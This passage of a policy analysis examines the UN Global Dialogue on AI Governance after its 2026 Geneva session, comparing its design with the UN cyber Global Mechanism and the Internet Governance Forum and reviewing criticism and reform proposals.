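- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
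- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

Few governments would object to anything in these four areas. The summary sets no deadlines and commits no one to action on them, and it carries only the co-chairs' authority. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The point about children is the most specific of the four and probably the easiest to turn into a joint project. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a child safety pledge at the opening, and the G7 had made commitments on the same subject three weeks earlier.

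### Criticism, and the case for a modest forum

Five civil society coalitions welcomed the session but found it less inclusive than promised. They write in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that stakeholders had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, a problem African participants also raised in Geneva. They also wanted the co-chairs to endorse bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, but the four areas of convergence include no prohibition. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event complained that organisations got a seat and a speaking slot but could not see whether their contributions changed anything, which would make open access less valuable.

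Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object to the Dialogue's design. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so another forum does little unless someone turns the evidence into obligations. They also thought the session seldom named the companies and governments responsible for these harms. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits.

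Some of their complaints should be directed at the states that wrote the resolution. AI in warfare was largely missing from the session, as they say, because the Assembly had excluded it. The co-chairs could not have produced enforceable limits, because governments had already dropped even a non-binding declaration from the draft. Aneja and Gupta also overstate the "absence of the United States", given Strickland's speech. Still, a single adviser is thin representation for the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

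Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues for a modest forum. It accepts that the AI Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China, but argues that it can do useful technical work for everyone else: common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators in different countries can read. Costa Rica proposed having a minimum version of this ready by 2027. A company in a small country could then show that it meets several sets of rules without paying for a separate certification for each. Some participants at the Brookings meeting valued the session as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

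The modest case is persuasive about what is possible while the United States rejects anything stronger. But it depends on someone doing the technical work, and the Dialogue cannot do enough of it in two days a year with no working groups. Other organisations or coalitions of willing governments would have to do most of it. The EJIL: Talk! post argues that universal access to AI is more promising, as the one recurring theme in Geneva that could yield commitments. Focusing on access would suit most governments, but it would leave the Panel's warnings about safety largely unaddressed.

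### Preparations for New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, to co-chair the second session. The session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

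Cha and Williams have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who only had to run a discussion and describe it. They must also find the common understandings that paragraph 8 calls for, in time for the Compact review in September 2027. The consultations are between governments, with stakeholders' contributions taken into account, so the most consequential part of the process will be less open than the session. In mid-November the co-chairs were still working out their plan for the coming months, according to Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation. De Mooij suggests they use the Panel's findings to guide both the consultations and the choice of themes. The Panel has begun to publish short thematic briefs, and the planned subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance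 instruments. Its next annual report will inform the May session.

Secretary-General Guterres, who has promoted the AI Dialogue throughout, leaves office at the end of December. Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish a body the General Assembly created, but could give it less attention. The AI Dialogue has no budget of its own, so a loss of attention would affect it quickly.

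## Which lessons from the cyber mechanism apply to the AI Dialogue?

States specified in their cyber agreement that the modalities (working rules) of the Global Mechanism "shall in no way create a precedent for any other UN process" (United Nations final report, Annex I, paragraph 15(m)).

Paragraph 15 introduces modalities for the participation of stakeholders, and the twelve items before (m) all concern that subject, so the natural reading is that (m) covers only the rules on who may attend and speak. A delegation could argue that it covers more, because (m) refers to the modalities "for this Global Mechanism" and does not mention stakeholders. But paragraph 3 of the same annex lists modalities separately from structure and decision-making, so even the wider reading would leave out the thematic groups and the consensus rule.

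If a government proposed in 2027 that states be allowed to object to companies that want to attend the AI Dialogue, the clause would prevent it from claiming that states had already accepted the principle in the cyber talks. It could still argue that the cyber rule works well, and opponents could point to the 50 organisations that states blocked in 2026.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a study for the Paris Peace Forum, comes close to making this comparison. It argues that cyber policy is a better guide for AI than aviation, chemicals or nuclear power, because cyber policy deals with similar infrastructure and equally rapid innovation. However, the study predates both bodies and concentrates on malicious uses of AI, a much narrower subject than the AI Dialogue's. EU Cyber Direct connects the two bodies' agendas but does not compare their rules. Judgements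 about which features would carry over are therefore inferences from the founding texts and one year of practice.

### The two bodies side by side

| | Global Mechanism | AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Cybersecurity between states, under five pillars | Non-military AI governance, under seven subjects |
| Permanence | Permanent | Yearly, with no end date, but open to reconsideration in the Compact review |
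| Meeting days | Ten a year, except in review years | Up to two a year |
| Outcome | Recommendations that states adopt | Co-chairs' summary, plus "common understandings" in 2027 |
| Decision rule | Consensus | None for the session, unspecified for the common understandings |
| Stakeholder access | One state can block accreditation | Open to "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Scientific input | Briefings by experts whom states nominate | Yearly report by the Scientific Panel |
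| Review | Conference every fifth year | Optional, in the Compact review |

With a shared template for reporting AI incidents, for example, companies and regulators would record the same facts each time, such as which system was involved, what it did, whom it harmed and whether a safeguard failed. Rice and Lindsey Curtet want better incident data and an authoritative way of classifying harms. They point out that the EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

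In the Global Mechanism, sponsors would have to narrow the template to incidents that affect security between states, such as intruders using an AI agent to shut down a power grid. They could build on the 2025 report, in which states agreed that common templates could help a government ask another for assistance during an attack on its critical infrastructure. The thematic group on security challenges could draft a recommendation for the plenary, where a single objection would block it. If no state objected, the whole membership would have endorsed the same form, and the capacity-building group could help officials learn to use it.

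In the AI Dialogue, the template could also cover a welfare system that wrongly rejects claimants or a chatbot that harms a child. A company or university could present the template, and no government could keep it out of the discussion. The session could not adopt it, but the co-chairs could describe it in their summary, and the Scientific Panel could choose to examine the evidence on incident reporting. In paragraph 9 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly also encourages UN agencies to consider the Dialogue's contributions in their capacity-building work, so an agency could help governments use the template without waiting for every state to approve it. In 2027 the co-chairs could try to include the idea in the common understandings.

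The rules of the two bodies would allow sponsors to develop the template in the AI Dialogue with the companies that hold the records, then take the part on cyber incidents to the Global Mechanism for endorsement.

### Three lessons about design

Permanence ended the fights over renewing the cyber mandate, but the AI Dialogue has less to gain from it. The Dialogue probably does not need a vote to continue, and permanent status alone would not give it staff, money or work between sessions. The Dialogue also changes both co-chairs every year, while a Global Mechanism chair normally serves for two years. A small standing secretariat would probably help the Dialogue more than permanent status.

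Making the mechanism permanent also caused disputes. EU Cyber Direct observes that a temporary group could postpone arguments about who makes organisational decisions between plenaries, because its arrangements would soon expire. A permanent body has to settle them, as the quarrel over the thematic groups' co-facilitators showed. EU Cyber Direct also warns that inequalities between delegations may build up over successive five-year cycles.

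A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, questions whether a standing UN discussion of capacity-building was what the cyber process most needed. Bilateral and regional programmes already do useful work, and some UN proposals might duplicate them. The same doubt applies to the AI Dialogue, where governments rank capacity-building first. Two more days of discussion a year will not by themselves train officials or pay for computing power.

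The second lesson, that a single track reduces the burden on small states, is sound but harder to apply. *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, published by interface, credits the 2025 agreement with preventing a return to competing UN groups. The General Assembly had created both of the earlier groups, so its members could agree on one successor. But most of the forums that compete with the AI Dialogue are outside the Assembly's control, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's work, the Council of Europe's treaty and China's new organisation.

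*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. It also states that 118 countries remain excluded from existing international initiatives, but Rice and Lindsey Curtet explain that this figure comes from a UN review of only seven initiatives outside the UN. Even so, many governments had no part in any of the seven, which strengthens the case for one forum open to everyone. Such a forum would not necessarily replace the other initiatives. In cyber diplomacy, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, with 76 parties, and the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, with 68 members, both operate outside the Global Mechanism.

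The third lesson is that settling the structure first and leaving priorities vague can make a deal possible, as it did in the cyber talks. Mráz and Filipová add that the mechanism's long-term value may depend less on its formal structure than on what states do with it. States took a similar approach to AI in 2025, when they created a forum and a panel without agreeing on any rules. But the cyber negotiators could leave future work vague because they already had a framework for the mechanism to work with. If governments now spend two years designing working groups for the AI Dialogue, they could end up with a well-organised body and very little agreed policy for it to carry out.

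### Where the comparison weakens

States endorsed the core cyber norms in 2015, eleven years before the Global Mechanism began work. *UN Norms*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the early expert groups' placing of cyberspace within existing law, above all the UN Charter, as an essential first step. Later diplomats therefore had a body of law to apply as well as debate.

The AI Dialogue can build on the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021 and on the broad commitments in the Global Digital Compact. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also think few states dispute that the core principles of international law apply to AI in general terms. But governments have no AI equivalent of the 11 cyber norms, a list short and specific enough that one delegation can ask another whether it is following a particular norm. The common understandings due in 2027 could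 begin such a list, but they could also be as general as the four areas of convergence from Geneva.

The subject matter may also make agreement harder. Rice and Lindsey Curtet found it somewhat easier for states to discuss the security and use of a technology than to control innovation on ethical grounds. The AI Dialogue's mandate focuses more on the ethical questions.

Another difference is that the cyber norms apply to governments, while private companies build most advanced AI systems. Under the norms, for instance, a government should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such centre. A promise by all governments to use AI responsibly would therefore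 not cover many important decisions, such as how a company tests a model before release.

The contrast is smaller than it appears, because companies also own most of the infrastructure in cyberspace. One of the 11 norms applies to them indirectly, since under it states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains. States could likewise agree on an AI norm under which they would require developers in their territory to report incidents. But only a few governments have leading developers to regulate, so a norm that 190 states accepted would do little about the most advanced systems if the United States and China ignored it. Open access also matters more in the AI Dialogue, because AI companies hold much of the information that governments need.

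The cyber talks took 27 years to agree on a permanent body, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet list slowness among the main failings of the process. The Scientific Panel measures the progress of AI agents in months. If the AI Dialogue took as long as the cyber talks, it would not have its first permanent working group until the 2050s, too late to govern today's technology.

However, the AI Dialogue will not necessarily take twenty-seven years. It was open to every state from its first day, so its diplomats can skip some of the arguments over format and the years that the cyber talks spent in small expert groups. But they cannot predict from one earlier case how long agreement on substance will take.

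### Consensus or a summary that nobody negotiates

Consensus gives a text authority because no government can later say that others imposed it. It also protects old agreements, although it lets a single state block new ones. Successive cyber groups have reaffirmed the earlier consensus reports, so a state that wanted to remove one of the 11 norms would need every other state to agree.

No state can veto a co-chairs' summary, but it carries less weight than a consensus report, as one example from the cyber talks suggests. In 2021 the first OEWG produced a report adopted by consensus and a separate summary by its chair, with a list of proposals attached. Four years later, in the 2025 final report, states reaffirmed the consensus report but only "noted" the summary, which had still not become a commitment.

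Summaries preserve ideas that a negotiated text might lose. Global Partners Digital complained that the 2025 cyber report failed to reflect several years of discussion. A chair writing alone could have recorded which proposals had broad support and who opposed them. The AI Dialogue's first co-chairs had that freedom because no government could veto their text. Their four areas of convergence are still cautious, presumably because they wanted to avoid offence and have every government recognise its views in the text.

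For now, the summary suits AI better as the main outcome. As long as the United States rejects global governance of AI, requiring consensus on everything would probably produce either a very thin text or none. But a forum that issues only summaries will struggle to build up commitments as the cyber groups did. The co-chairs of the 2027 session have to produce both a summary and common understandings. They could keep the common understandings short and specific, and use the summary to record ideas that most governments support but some oppose. If they treat "agree" in paragraph 8 as requiring consensus, one state could block the common understandings but not the summary.

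The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder, an underlying problem that neither kind of document solves.

### Where the two bodies already meet

The diplomat Egriselda López helped lead both processes for about five months in 2026. She became co-chair of the first AI Dialogue on 31 October 2025 and chair of the Global Mechanism on 30 March 2026. EU Cyber Direct welcomed the overlap as a chance to connect the two communities, but called it "possibly fleeting". The overlap ended with the September summary, which concluded López's role in the AI Dialogue.

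EU Cyber Direct had also warned that the two sets of talks would run in parallel unless somebody deliberately linked them. It suggested a shared pool of experts, agendas that refer to each other and a joint approach to capacity-building. These steps now depend on cooperation between López and the AI Dialogue's new co-chairs, Cha and Williams. All three are ambassadors to the UN in New York, so coordination should be easy if they want it. Small delegations would benefit most, since the same few people may have to cover both subjects.

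The two subjects overlap. In the 2025 cyber report, states recorded that AI models had made malicious activity easier, including through AI-generated malware, and called for securing AI systems and their training data. According to UNIDIR, speakers at the July 2026 plenary, including France, Japan and Brazil, described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically and produces convincing phishing messages at scale. In December, the thematic group on security challenges is due to discuss technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, so AI will almost certainly come up.

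Some delegations in July asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate UN work on the impact and governance of AI. That is reasonable if it means leaving questions such as model testing to the AI Dialogue. But the Dialogue cannot discuss military AI, so it is a poor place to consider how a state's armed forces may use AI agents in a cyber operation. If the Mechanism also avoided that question to prevent duplication, neither forum would address it. A better division would have the Mechanism cover AI-enabled attacks and states' responses to them, the Dialogue cover the safeguards that developers build into their systems, and both cover the security of the systems themselves.

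### The World Summit as a rival precedent

The Internet Governance Forum may be a closer precedent for the AI Dialogue than the Global Mechanism is. It came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments there disagreed over who should oversee the internet's core technical functions, and the United States resisted giving the UN control. The governments settled for the Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts can discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions.

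The Forum first met in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed the mandate in 2010 and 2015 and made the Forum permanent in December 2025, five months after states agreed on the Global Mechanism. The Forum still has no power to negotiate rules. Rice and Lindsey Curtet value it because its ideas reach national and international bodies that do make decisions.

Like the Forum, the AI Dialogue has open membership, emphasizes discussion, and began amid American opposition to UN control. EEAS lists the Summit's own yearly forum among the three main events of the Dialogue's first week in Geneva. If the AI Dialogue follows the Forum's precedent, it could last for decades, and even become permanent, without producing a negotiated commitment.

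The World Summit is the better guide to how the AI Dialogue works today, but the cyber talks are more useful for judging what must change before the Dialogue could do more. In the cyber talks, governments on both sides wanted a state-led body with agreed outcomes, and each side could win a vote to create its own. No comparable contest has yet developed over AI. Even a forum limited to discussion can have more support than the AI Dialogue does. The Internet Governance Forum, for example, has a small secretariat and an advisory group that plans its programme.

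### Proposals for a stronger Dialogue

New York University's Center on International Cooperation has published one of the more detailed plans. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the AI Dialogue prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out:

- a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure
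- a declaration on information integrity, covering synthetic media, elections and human oversight
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, possibly with a voluntary trust fund
- guidelines for governments that buy and use AI
- a mechanism to help different national rules work together
- a paper setting out options for coordinating the many existing institutions

The proposed process would take 24 months. Consultations in the first six months would settle the outline, experts would work out the details over the next year, and governments would negotiate the text in the last six months before sending it to the General Assembly. A light secretariat would coordinate the process, with advice from a small group of governments, companies, academics and civil society organisations. Stakeholders would contribute at every stage, but only governments would make decisions.

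The plan adopts the most useful part of the cyber experience, continuous work between meetings, but it goes well beyond the Dialogue's mandate. Camelli and de Mooij call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", yet the last phase of their plan requires a negotiating text. They want "enforceable expectations" for platforms, although governments had already dropped even a non-binding declaration from the resolution. They also expect the Scientific Panel to define test protocols and recommend benchmarks, while the resolution limits it to assessing existing research without prescribing policy.

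They hoped the first session would secure political agreement on the outline. In Geneva, the co-chairs instead ran a broad discussion and summarised it. Supporters of the full plan would now need the General Assembly to give the Dialogue new powers during the Compact review. Opponents could demand consensus there, as they did in the cyber talks.

Parts of the plan could start sooner. The Secretary-General could have officials map existing institutions if current budgets could cover the staff. UN agencies could publish voluntary guidance for governments that buy AI systems, and willing regulators could test a common incident report. In its September article, the Center on International Cooperation argues that the months between sessions will determine whether broad participation leads to common political understanding. The article identifies child protection as a prominent theme of the first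 session, so a small project on reporting AI harms to children would be a plausible place to begin.
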